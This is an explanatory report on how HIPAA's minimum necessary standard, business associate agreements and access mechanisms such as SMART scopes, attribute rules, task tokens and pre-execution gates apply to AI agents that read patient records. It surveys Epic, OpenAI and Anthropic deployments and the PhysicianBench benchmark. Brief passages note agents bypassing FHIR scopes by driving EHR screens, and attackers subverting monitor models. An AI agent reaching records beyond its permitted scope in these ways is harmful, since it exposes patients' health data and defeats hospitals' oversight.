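If the vendor de-identifies the text before sending it to the model, the model provider needs no BAA. De-identification is easier with laboratory values than with visit notes, where a mention that the patient is the town's only vet may identify them even after the software has removed their name. The vendor needs permission in its own BAA to de-identify the hospital's data for the vendor's purposes.

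### Tools that join the chain later

A BAA chain works only if someone knows in advance which companies will receive PHI. An AI agent whose developers let it find and use new tools during a task could send PHI to a company that hasn't signed a BAA.

An agent can disclose PHI even to a tool that returns no patient data. If it includes a patient's name and diagnosis in a search of a public drug reference, the company that runs the reference receives PHI. If it searches only for the name of the drug, the company probably doesn't. A list of approved tools is therefore partly a legal document, and the hospital or vendor should check what the agent sends to each tool, as well as what comes back, before adding the tool to the list.

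### What a BAA must and may not allow

Section 164.504(e) sets the required contents of a BAA. The agreement has to state how the business associate may use and disclose PHI, and it must let the covered entity end the contract over a serious violation. The business associate must promise, among other things, to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the agreement permits or the law requires
- protect the PHI, and follow the Security Rule for electronic PHI
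- report any use or disclosure that the agreement does not allow, including breaches
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help the covered entity answer patients who want to see or correct their records
- make its relevant books and records available to HHS
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible

A BAA may not authorise a use or disclosure that would violate the Privacy Rule if the covered entity did it, according to HHS's answers on the minimum necessary standard. The regulation has two narrow exceptions. A business associate may use PHI for its own management and administration, and it may combine data from several covered entities to analyse their operations for them.

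The hospital's internal limits therefore bind the vendor's agent too. If the hospital has decided that billing does not require psychiatric notes, its BAA cannot give an outside billing agent access to those notes, even with a clause that allows the vendor to use "any PHI needed for the services." Such a clause leaves someone else to decide what is needed, and that may be an engineer who goes by what the tool returns.

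In HHS's sample BAA, the business associate agrees to follow the covered entity's minimum necessary policies. This clause is of little use if the vendor has never seen those policies. For an agent, the hospital could attach a schedule to the contract listing each task, the categories of record it requires, and the tools the agent may use. Developers can build permissions from this list, and the hospital can later compare it with the records the agent opened.

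A signed BAA allows the vendor to receive PHI, but it does not make every transfer lawful. The amount sent to the vendor, and the amount the vendor passes to the model provider, must still meet the minimum necessary standard.

### Terms for AI

Contracts for AI services now often need terms that older BAAs lack. At the April 2026 National HIPAA Summit, lawyers from Morgan Lewis and other panelists discussed limits on using PHI to train models, more precise definitions of permitted uses, and audit rights. This advice comes from lawyers who draft these contracts, so it is better evidence of what hospitals are asking for than of what vendors accept.

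Training is probably the hardest of these terms. If a vendor uses a hospital's old approval requests to improve that hospital's own agent, it has a fair argument that it is working on the hospital's behalf. The argument is much weaker if the vendor uses the same records to improve a product it sells to everyone. The vendor might say that product development is part of its "management and administration", but that exception is for running a business, and this reading would extend it to most of what the business sells. The vendor might also say that it is combining several hospitals' data to analyse their operations, but that fits only if the analysis serves the hospitals that supplied the data. A hospital that wants to avoid this dispute can prohibit training on PHI or allow it only for stated purposes.

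Training also complicates the duty to return or destroy PHI. A vendor cannot easily remove one patient's details from a trained model that has memorised them. If destruction is not feasible, the regulation requires the business associate to keep protecting the PHI and to limit its further use. It is hard to see how a vendor could do this for a model it has already supplied to other customers.

Retention terms now have to cover more copies of patient data, because an agent's prompts, tool results, memory and logs may sit with different companies, each with its own deletion schedule. If a model provider keeps prompts for thirty days to look for misuse, it holds the hospital's PHI for that long, even if the agent vendor deletes its own copy immediately. But Morgan Lewis warns that deleting the data behind an AI-written clinical note may raise questions about the duty to preserve evidence for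 litigation and about what the health care provider told patients.

HIPAA requires the vendor to impose the same restrictions down the chain of subcontractors, but it does not give the hospital a veto over who those subcontractors are. A hospital can negotiate for a list of them and for notice before the vendor changes its model provider. These terms are useful because a vendor may be able to switch models with a small software change, and the hospital would see no sign of it except perhaps a change in the drafts.

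Audit rights matter for a similar reason. HIPAA does not require a covered entity to supervise its business associates day by day, and a hospital can't tell from an agent's finished answer whether the agent opened records it didn't mention. The hospital needs a right to inspect the log of tool calls, because the vendor's security certificate would not reveal that access. If a subcontractor keeps the log, the vendor must have secured the same right from the subcontractor.

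Hospitals may need to reopen existing contracts anyway, and could add terms for AI at the same time. Pennic reports that the November 2026 Privacy Rule includes an extended transition period for modifying qualifying BAAs.

### The patient's own agent

A patient can also use an AI agent, but HIPAA treats that agent differently because the patient is not a covered entity and a company that works for the patient is not a business associate of the hospital. Kristen Valdes, the founder of the health-data company b.well, told a conference that she manages more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*, 2026). An agent that collected and read all those records would be useful to her.

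The November 2026 rule makes this kind of collection easier. It defines a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic's examples include tools in Medicare's app library and apps that let people retrieve their own records through TEFCA, the national framework for exchanging health records. According to Health Data Management, a patient's right of access now expressly includes receiving electronic records through such an app, if the organisation can readily produce them in that form. Organisations will have 15 calendar days to respond instead of 30, and may extend the deadline once by 30 days.

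The minimum necessary standard does not limit these transfers, because it exempts disclosures to the individual. A patient who wants to know the date of a tetanus jab can have an agent download the whole chart to find it. The hospital cannot insist on a smaller request, and it has few grounds to refuse the app. OCR's guidance on patients' right of access allows it to refuse if the connection would pose an unacceptable security risk to PHI on its own systems.

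Once the records reach the app, HIPAA usually stops protecting that copy, though the hospital's own copy stays protected. Whether HIPAA covers the app's copy depends on whom the app serves. The definition of business associate includes a company that offers a personal health record to patients "on behalf of a covered entity". So a company needs a BAA if a hospital hires it to put a chat agent in the hospital's patient portal, but not if a patient signs up with it directly. The agent and the screen may look identical in both cases, so patients may well not notice the difference.

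Health data can also come under HIPAA after starting outside it. When a patient's agent sends the hospital a summary of home blood pressure readings, the hospital's copy becomes PHI on receipt, but the app's copy stays outside HIPAA.

### What protects the records outside HIPAA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to vendors of personal health records, certain related companies, and their service providers. After a breach of unsecured identifiable health information, a vendor must notify the affected consumers, the FTC, and in some cases the media, or face civil penalties.

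A "breach" here includes an app's disclosure of sensitive health information without the user's authorization, even if no hacker is involved. The FTC took this position in its *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021). The statement also treated an app as a personal health record if the app can draw information from several sources, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. A 2024 revision wrote both positions into the rule itself, so little changed for health apps when the FTC withdrew the statement in the second half of 2026. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason that the revision had superseded the statement.

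An agent that combines hospital records with data from a patient's watch fits the rule's idea of a personal health record well. If its operator passes the patient's diagnoses to an advertiser without authorization, the operator has to notify the patient. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot fits when someone only pastes in a test result. The company could argue that it offers a conversation and not a health record, but that argument weakens once the chatbot connects to hospitals and wearables.

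The FTC rule does not set a minimum necessary standard. An agent that downloads twenty years of records to answer one question has not caused a breach if the patient authorised the download. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In July 2026, it and several states brought a case against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its privacy practices. Such cases often depend on what a company promised its users.

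Some states go further than federal law. Horowitz (2026), in *Who oversees digital health?*, describes federal oversight as split between agencies, with state rules on top. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to a minimum necessary standard for consumer apps. Without the consumer's consent, a company may collect only the health data necessary to provide the product or service the consumer requested. It must also limit its employees' and contractors' access to what those purposes require. If an app loaded a user's full chart to set a medication reminder, the company would have to show that the reminder required it or that the user had consented to the wider collection. The Act does not apply to PHI under HIPAA, so it covers the patient's agent but not the hospital's.

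Protection therefore varies with where the patient lives. Congress is considering a national rule. In August 2026, a Senate committee sent the full Senate a bill that would create HIPAA-like duties for health apps and wearable devices (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*).

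## Which health care agents are in use, and what records can they reach?

By late 2026, US hospitals were using AI agents mainly to summarise charts, draft notes and prepare paperwork for insurers. OpenAI publishes fairly exact instructions on what its hospital product can open. Epic, the largest maker of electronic health record (EHR) software in the US, has published much less about what its assistants can open.

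### What the adoption figures count

The most widely quoted adoption figure covers far more than agents. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. According to *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), the survey listed 17 uses of AI. The 81% combines the 72% of physicians who reported at least one of these uses with the 9% who were not sure which ones their practices used. One of the uses is summarising research, so the 81% can include doctors who have never given AI access to a patient's chart.

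Ashoo also cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI built into their EHR software, such as systems that flag patients at risk of sepsis. These systems read charts, but they generally compute a score from inputs that a developer chose beforehand. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 46% didn't know whether a provider had used AI in their care, and 16% said one had.

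In March, Epic (2026) reported that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but it did not define "use". Epic offers 120 ready-made AI features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A hospital that has switched on one of them may therefore count the same as a hospital that relies on dozens. Counts for individual tools are more informative. More than 300 health care organisations use Epic's chart summaries, and 11 health systems use its charting tool for bedside nurses. Epic's design choices affect many people because it has 43.7% of the hospital EHR market and holds records on more than 325 million patients.

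Most hospitals already have the interface an outside agent would need. The share with FHIR-based interfaces rose from 84% in 2019 to 93% in 2024, according to *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a presentation by the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC). Hospitals set up many of these interfaces to give patients their own records, and the figure does not show how many hospitals let agents use them.

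### Epic's built-in assistants

Epic has three assistants: Art for clinicians, Penny for billing and Emmie for patients.

Epic's Art summarises a patient's record before a visit. The summary can include notes from other organisations, received through Epic's exchange network, Care Everywhere. A second tool, Chart with Art, listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues orders for the clinician to review. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic also planned a search function for 2026 that answers clinicians' questions from notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. Those sources make up most of a chart, although a clinician who treats the patient can usually open all of it.

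Art and Emmie also work together in a redesigned office visit. Emmie asks the patient questions beforehand, and the two assistants list topics for the doctor. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to start using this format. Five doctors in a collaborative run by Epic were also using it, so the deployment is still small.

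The minimum necessary standard clearly applies to Penny's work, because its purpose is payment. Penny drafts answers to insurers' questions about prescriptions that need approval, helps assign billing codes and writes appeals against denied claims. Epic reports that Summit Health, a New Jersey medical group, submits these approval requests in 42% less time with Penny, and that staff accept 92% of its responses without edits.

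That acceptance rate could mean that the drafts are good or that staff barely check them. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain discussed a different tool, which drafts replies to patients' messages, and said that a person who sends every draft unedited is using it incorrectly. Hospitals therefore have to monitor how staff use the drafts. But even a careful reviewer sees only the draft, not what Penny read to write it.

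Epic plans to remove some of that review. It has said that Penny will eventually complete coding sessions and submit appeals on its own, within guardrails that each organisation sets. Appeals disclose PHI to insurers, so a hospital may then disclose PHI in an appeal that no employee has seen.

Emmie's question-and-answer feature, Ask Emmie, uses the patient's own record to answer health questions inside MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Sutter Health in California was the first to use it, in March 2026. Five months later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the feature had saved Ochsner's call centre more than 1,000 hours over ten months. That period began before Sutter's launch, so the figure presumably includes earlier Emmie features.

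Hospitals can also build their own agents with Epic's Agent Factory, without writing code. ECU Health in North Carolina built one that summarises requests to transfer patients, and Epic estimates that it saves 20 hours a week. Early adopters are using Agent Factory now, and Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027. An Epic executive told MedCity News (2026) that customers deploy these agents with "the existing guardrails and controls". This suggests that Epic's existing limits apply to custom agents, but the statement doesn't specify whether an agent uses an employee's login or has its own account.

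Epic's March statement and the Fierce Healthcare report leave the same question open for Art, Penny and Emmie. Neither source also describes what Epic logs when an assistant reads a chart. Epic may well cover both points in its customer manuals, so the gap in public information is not evidence that the controls are missing.

### ChatGPT connected to a hospital's charts

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect ChatGPT to their Epic records. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the chart and cites the supporting entries. In some deployments it appears inside the EHR software.

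OpenAI's connection between ChatGPT and electronic health records (EHRs) is on sale, but there is little evidence of routine use. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai. UCSF Health, the pilot partner for the EHR connection, said it was "exploring" how the connection could help its clinical teams. AdventHealth, another launch partner, praised ChatGPT's use with business data and did not mention patient charts.

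OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* sets out how a hospital grants access:

1. The hospital's Epic team enables OpenAI's app and confirms which FHIR interfaces and users it has approved.
2. An administrator of the hospital's ChatGPT workspace publishes the plugin to chosen staff roles.
3. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account.
4. Epic applies its usual restrictions on which charts that clinician can open.

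The plugin can read clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results. It cannot change a record, place an order or message a patient. Because every request runs under the user's sign-in, a billing clerk and a cardiologist at the same hospital could get different results from the same question.

None of these steps limits access to what a particular question needs. OpenAI tells users to "use only the patient information needed for the task". A clinician can follow that advice by asking a narrow question, but OpenAI's instructions don't explain how ChatGPT selects the notes it fetches. The purpose can also change while access stays the same. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists drafting letters seeking insurers' approval among the product's uses. A doctor whose sign-in opens the full chart for treatment could use the same connection to write such a letter, and the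 hospital would have to rely on its own policy to limit what ChatGPT reads.

Human approval also depends on settings. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes one option that requires ChatGPT to ask before it reads anything from a connected app, and another that lets it read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. The available options vary by workspace and app. With a read-only plugin, ChatGPT would never ask for approval under the second option.

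OpenAI's logs of app activity can include the request ChatGPT sent and related information from the response. Coverage varies by app, and OpenAI advises customers to confirm it before relying on the logs for compliance. OpenAI does not state what the logs contain for the Epic plugin. Its *Compliance API documentation* gives a retention period of 30 days, so a hospital that wants to keep the logs longer has to download them continuously.

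OpenAI tested the connected product with physicians, who gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses and rated 99.1% of the responses safe. The ratings covered the answers, and OpenAI did not report how much of each chart ChatGPT had read.

### Claude's reference data and consumer records

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. The connectors it announced for hospitals and insurers reach reference data, none of which includes patient charts: Medicare's coverage rules, diagnosis and procedure codes, the national register of providers and the medical literature. Anthropic also supplied a template for reviewing requests for insurers' approval, in which Claude checks patient records against coverage criteria and proposes a decision for the insurer to review. The organisation using the template has to supply the records, so it decides what Claude can see.

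Anthropic has connected Claude to medical records for individual subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), users of one connector, HealthEx, verify their identity and link their patient portal logins, and Claude then retrieves the relevant portions of the record for each question. Users can revoke access at any time. The minimum necessary standard does not limit this agent because it is the patient's own, but its makers still describe it as fetching data question by question. They have a practical reason to limit what it fetches, since a smaller extract costs less to process and is easier for the model to use.

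Larger deployments may follow. In July, Optum, UnitedHealth Group's services arm, announced that it would deploy Claude across its claims operations (Pennic, 2026, *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude*). Anthropic's head of health care, Syed Mohiuddin, said in November that AI can already help with administrative work but that acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation (Deans, 2026, *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*). If Mohiuddin is right about records, the companies building clinical agents will have good reason to ask hospitals for wider access.

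### Transcription tools and other agents that now do more

Several companies that began by transcribing visits now sell tools that also read the patient's chart or carry out tasks. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Abridge has extended its chart-connected agent across more than 300 health systems. That figure counts the health systems where clinicians can use the agent, and far fewer clinicians may use it than have access. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Heidi, another transcription company, relaunched its product in October to carry out tasks after a visit. The ten million tasks in the headline come from a product launch and are weak evidence of what hospitals have delegated.

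A transcription tool needs audio of the visit and perhaps a list of the patient's medications to spell their names correctly. A tool that answers questions about the patient needs the chart, so a hospital that approved a transcription tool should not assume that its approval covers this second kind.

In August, Oracle Health, Epic's competitor, added chart review, dictation and automated coding of doctors' fees to its Clinical AI Agent in the US, according to *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026). Chart review is used for treatment, while fee coding is used for payment, so if a hospital gave the whole product one set of permissions, the coding function would have access that the hospital could justify only for chart review.

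Agents also answer hospital phones. MUSC Health in South Carolina uses Emily, a voice agent made by SoundHound AI and integrated with Epic. In July, it extended Emily to its retail and specialty pharmacies (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). An agent that answers calls has to establish who is calling before it reveals anything from a record.

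Some automation of insurers' approvals does not need an agent. The health systems Ochsner, Froedtert ThedaCare, Denver Health and Summit Health now run real-time checks inside Epic to find out from an insurer whether a planned service needs approval (Pennic, 2026, *Epic Launches Coverage Requirements Discovery API*). The checks use a standard interface, so developers can decide beforehand which data each check sends.

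### Connections announced for 2027

Most of these agents work inside one company's software or through one approved connection. Epic intends to open its software in both directions. In October it announced Connectors, which lets Art, Emmie, Penny and hospitals' custom agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's catalogue from March 2027.

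Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software through MCP in 2027. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other companies, announced this at a conference on 18 November. She did not give a release month or specify which functions outside agents could use, so it is too early to say what records they will reach. Epic says patients and health systems should choose which applications connect, which would leave a hospital responsible for judging each one.

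At the same event, Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health said that MCP would be subject to any limits on what the EHR makes available. Keeler added that software can sometimes do more through the EHR's ordinary screens than through an official interface, which gives developers a reason to build agents that click through the screens. FHIR scopes would not restrict such an agent, which could read anything visible to the login it uses.

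Two other announcements are at an early stage. Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). On 4 December, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI reference tool for doctors, began offering hospitals free systemwide integration with their EHR software (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A free offer could spread quickly because a hospital department can accept it without a large purchase that would prompt a review.

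### PhysicianBench: a clinical agent's tools in full

Companies rarely publish the complete list of tools they give an agent. Researchers at Stanford did so in May 2026 for a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, gave 12 language models the same 14 tools:

- nine that search a record through FHIR, for demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes and existing orders for tests or referrals
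- four that create entries, namely medication orders, orders for tests or referrals, appointments and messages
- one that writes a file, such as a management plan

The set is wider than that of OpenAI's Epic plugin, which can create nothing. The agents could not edit or delete existing entries.

Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. They took the records from Stanford's de-identified database and altered them further, so the tests exposed no PHI. Each task gives the agent a role, a patient's record number, a date and a list of things to do. The agent has up to 100 rounds of tool calls, and the average task takes 27 calls. Scripts then check whether the right orders exist, and a language model grades the agent's written reasoning.

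In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were producing too little hormone. It first requested her demographics, diagnoses, active medications, 50 laboratory results, 50 vital signs and her social history, which included her former occupation. It then searched for particular results, such as cortisol. It could have started with those, because most of the search tools accept filters for date or type. Whether it read too much is debatable, since a specialist might also want a broad view of a patient with unexplained fatigue. Even with these records, it misidentified the type of adrenal disease and recommended a drug that the patient did not need.

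GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of completing a task three times in a row was 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open-weight model, completed 19%. Developers have released stronger models since May, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 performed best partly because it explored the records more deeply, making about 42 tool calls per task compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi-K2.6 also made about 42 calls and completed 17% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 16 and completed 29%. Reading more of the chart may help a model that reasons well, but it clearly isn't enough on its own.

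The benchmark also rewards agents for reading widely. The instructions tell the agent to "retrieve all relevant clinical data", and its score depends on whether it found the necessary data, with no penalty described for opening more than it needed. A developer tuning an agent for a high score would have no reason to limit what it opens.

The set-up is a poor model for hospital permissions because each test server held only one patient's record, so an agent could not open the wrong chart. With the same tools on a hospital's live system, an agent could search for patients by name or date of birth and open any record its credentials allowed. The agents' orders also took effect on the test server without anyone's approval. The researchers did log every model response, tool call and result, which is more than any of the commercial products above documents publicly.

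### How the cases grant access

The table compares the best-documented cases. "Not stated" refers to the public announcements and instructions described above, and customers may have fuller documentation.

| System | Task | Reads | Writes | Credentials | Human approval | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's Art | Visit summaries and notes | The patient's record, including notes from other organisations | Draft notes and queued orders | Not stated | Clinician reviews drafts | Not stated |
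| Epic's Penny | Insurers' approvals, coding and appeals | Not stated in detail | Draft responses and letters | Not stated | Staff can accept or edit responses; Epic plans independent submission | Not stated |
| Ask Emmie | Patients' questions | The patient's own record | Answers to the patient | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ChatGPT's Epic plugin | Clinicians' questions about a chart | Notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results | Nothing in Epic | The clinician's own Epic account | Depends on settings | Varies by app; contents for Epic not stated |
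| Claude with HealthEx | A consumer's questions | Relevant portions of the linked records | Nothing described | The patient's portal logins | The patient opts in and can revoke access | Not stated |
| PhysicianBench agents | Specialist consultations | Nine kinds of FHIR search, one patient per server | Orders, appointments, messages and files | Not stated | None | Every step |

Where the makers explain an agent's access to records, it is usually tied to a particular person. ChatGPT can open the records that the clinician using it can open, and Claude can open the records that the patient has linked. This is narrower than a single account with access to every chart in the hospital, but it can still be broad because hospitals often let treating clinicians open entire records. The breadth depends on the roles that the hospital set up for people, in many cases years before it had an agent.

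The makers also restrict what agents can write to records more than what they can read. OpenAI's plugin cannot write to Epic, and Epic's assistants mostly produce drafts for an employee to check. This makes sense for patient safety, since a wrong prescription can do immediate harm. But reading a chart is itself a use of PHI, and the agent has already read the chart by the time an employee approves the draft.

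No hospital product in the table is documented as having permission to reach only the records each task needs. HealthEx comes closest, but Fortune describes only what Claude retrieves, and the user may have given it permission to retrieve much more. Hospitals may have set such limits without publishing them when they configured Epic, by choosing particular FHIR interfaces or staff roles.

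## How can the standard be turned into permissions for an agent?

A hospital writes its minimum necessary policy in terms of jobs and purposes, but record systems enforce access through accounts, record types, dates and tokens. Someone has to translate the policy into those settings, and how closely the result follows the policy depends on the mechanism. The options, from coarsest to finest, are a shared service account, role-based access, SMART scopes, attribute-based rules, tokens tied to one task, and a check on each tool call. If a hospital combines them, the agent can read only what all of them allow.

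### A shared service account

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The simplest way to connect an agent is to give it one service account that can open every chart. The agent then has the same access regardless of who is asking or what the task is, so the account can't apply any of the limits in the hospital's policy.

Financial firms have already had problems with this arrangement. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that worked on customer identity checks. Its tools ran on broad service accounts because the access software could not tie a credential to one agent's task. Nobody had misused the tools, but the agent could do more than an individual case required, and no role in the access review justified the extra access. A hospital could face the same finding under section 164.514(d)(2), which covers the access an agent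 has, whether or not the agent uses it.

Agents keep broad access partly because nobody is well placed to write narrower permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not it needs them. The user directing the agent may know nothing about security. Hospitals have an advantage over most organisations because HIPAA already requires them to write down which jobs need which records.

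### Role-based access

Role-based access gives permissions to a role, usually a job, and to any person or program assigned to it. It is the closest technical match to HIPAA's rule for internal uses, which also sets access by job and category of record. A clinic can create a role for the agent that prepares approval requests, allowing it to read diagnoses and visit notes but not laboratory results.

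A role does not specify why the agent is opening a particular chart, so the approvals agent could open the notes of a patient whose scan the insurer approved last year. The clinic can reduce this problem by creating a separate role for each task, but then it has more roles to maintain.

Accounts also tend to accumulate permissions they don't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. Hospital systems may differ, but a role set up years ago for a busy department is a doubtful starting point for an agent's permissions.

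### SMART scopes

A SMART scope is a short string with up to four parts: the level of access, the type of record, the permitted actions and an optional filter. Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, the documentation for one health data server, lists this broad scope:

`patient/*.rs`

The word "patient" limits the scope to one patient, the asterisk covers every type of record the server supports, and "rs" lets the program read records and search for them. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* gives a narrow scope for one patient's laboratory results. With CODES standing in for the long identifier of HL7's list of categories, it looks like this:

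`patient/Observation.rs?category=CODES|laboratory`

"Observation" is FHIR's record type for measurements and findings. The filter after the question mark limits observations to laboratory results, which excludes, for example, most blood pressure readings.

The first word can also be "user" or "system". EHR maker Greenway Health's documentation, *Authorization Scopes*, explains that an app with a user-level scope can't retrieve every patient in a practice if the signed-in user isn't allowed to. A system-level scope needs no user, so a background agent with `system/*.rs` has access close to that of a shared service account.

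Record systems that meet US certification requirements must support filters on two record types. Programs can filter diagnoses and other conditions by three categories, and observations by five, including laboratory results, vital signs and social history. For notes, HL7 only recommends a filter, which separates clinical notes from other documents but cannot separate an orthopaedic note from a psychiatric one. A filter also admits every record in the chosen category, even if that record also belongs to a more sensitive one.

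Servers may offer more filters than these, but an agent's developer can't count on it. The required filters cannot restrict access by date range, by condition (such as a knee problem) or by purpose. A scope also cannot return only part of a record.

In version 1 of HL7's standard, *Scopes and Launch Context* described broad access for apps as "consistent with current common practices" and noted that the user's privileges also limited it. HL7 now tells developers to request only the access they need. It also warns that people often choose "select all" when an app offers that option, so a developer who requests too much access may well receive it.

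An agent with the `offline_access` scope can keep its access after its access token expires. According to HL7, a program with this scope receives a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens even after the user has gone offline. A hospital that wants an agent's access to end with the task should withhold that scope.

### Attribute-based rules

An attribute-based rule decides each request from facts about the requester, the record, the action and the circumstances. It can combine conditions that roles and scopes handle separately or not at all, such as the clerk's department and the age of the note. Neupane and colleagues write the decision as a formula:

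Authorize(s, o, a) ⇔ ⋀ᵢ φᵢ(Aₛ, Aₒ, a, E)

- s is the subject, meaning the user or agent that wants access, and Aₛ is its attributes: role, department and clearance.
- o is the object, meaning the data, and Aₒ is its attributes: type, sensitivity and owner.
- a is the action, such as reading or writing.
- E is the environment, such as the time of day or the security of the network.
- Each φᵢ is a condition on these attributes that is either true or false.
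- ⋀ᵢ means that all the conditions must be true, and ⇔ means that the system grants access if they are and refuses it if any of them is not.

In an example from Neupane and colleagues, a cardiologist may read data with a sensitivity of 2 or less between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A permission can also carry duties, such as logging the access and removing identifiers. For an outside company's model, they also require that a business associate agreement with the company be in force, so the software checks the agreement before it sends any protected health information.

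Purpose can be one of the attributes. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes purpose-based control as a separate type, which compares the purpose of an access with the purpose the organisation collected the data for. Either way, the purpose has to come from a source the hospital trusts. The work queue that assigned the task is a better source than the agent, which could state whatever purpose gets its request approved.

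Neupane and colleagues present their design as work in progress, and their machine-readable version of the cardiologist rule doesn't match the written one. It omits the limit on sensitivity and adds one on the type of data. A privacy officer who approved the written rule wouldn't notice the difference unless someone tested the code.

The design also keeps a running risk score, which makes sense because many small requests can add up to a whole chart. The score is the total sensitivity of the items accessed multiplied by the number of accesses, and the example limits are 20 for a cardiologist and 10 for a billing clerk. But the score rises quickly. If every item has the lowest sensitivity, 1, the score equals the square of the number of items, so the clerk exceeds the limit at the fourth item and the cardiologist at the fifth. Either limit would block an approval request that needs a dozen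 entries.

In a preliminary test on 200 simulated requests, the software made the right decision 99.1% of the time and took about 12 milliseconds. The test measured whether the software followed its rules. It did not address the harder question of whether such rules match what real tasks need.

### Tokens tied to one task and one patient

A task token gives an agent access for one piece of work and then expires. The Argonaut Project's *Permission Ticket Architecture* (2026), a draft from an industry group that develops FHIR specifications, describes one way to do this. A trusted issuer checks who wants the data and why, then signs a ticket that names one patient and the limits on access. A program presents the ticket to the organisation that holds the records, and the organisation checks it and issues an ordinary access token.

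The token covers only the overlap of five things: what the program requests, what the ticket allows, what the program's registration allows, the rules for that type of ticket, and the record holder's own policy. If the record holder can't enforce one of the ticket's limits, it must reject the ticket. This prevents a system from ignoring a date range it can't process and releasing records from all dates.

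A sample ticket in the project's *Use Case Catalog* covers one patient's allergies, conditions, observations and medication orders over five years, and expires an hour after it is issued. That ticket is for patients fetching their own records, but the format would also suit an agent's task.

The draft's nearest equivalent to the minimum necessary standard is a ticket for insurers that are deciding a claim. The *Constraint* page limits access to the visits the claim covers and cites HIPAA's standard as a reason. The provider may release the records it associates with those visits, including current problems, medications and allergies that have no recorded link to a visit. For now, only the provider that issued a ticket can accept it, because the limit depends on how that provider links its records. The ticket also assumes that the care has already taken place, so a clinic would have to build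 its own version for a knee scan, which needs approval beforehand.

The Argonaut Project lets record holders and networks decide whether AI agents may use tickets. The draft also does not limit how the recipient uses the data or how long the recipient keeps them.

### A check before each tool call

A pre-execution gate checks the details of each tool call before it runs, so it can refuse a request for a 2019 psychiatric note while the agent is working on a knee scan. It can enforce any written condition that software can check, including whether the task needs the data. When the gate that Lee and colleagues tested applied this condition, it nearly eliminated unneeded access to identifiers.

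AWS's reference design limits an agent's access at three levels, though AWS gives no test results for it. A policy at the gateway determines which tools the agent can call. Each tool then checks the staff member's identity before it opens a record, instead of relying on the agent's authority. Finally, the tool returns only certain fields. For example, the coverage tool that exposed a Social Security number in the unprotected version returns only the patient's coverage status and network.

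The hard part is writing the criteria, which for approval requests depend on the insurer. HL7's *The onus for determining the minimum necessary for HIPAA payment falls on payers*, a change request for its prior authorization standard, led to proposed wording that the data an insurer needs depend on the context and the insurer's business rules. A gate for knee scans therefore needs each insurer's current list of required data. A hospital could have a second language model judge what is necessary, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that attackers can subvert such monitors too.

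### The knee scan in numbers

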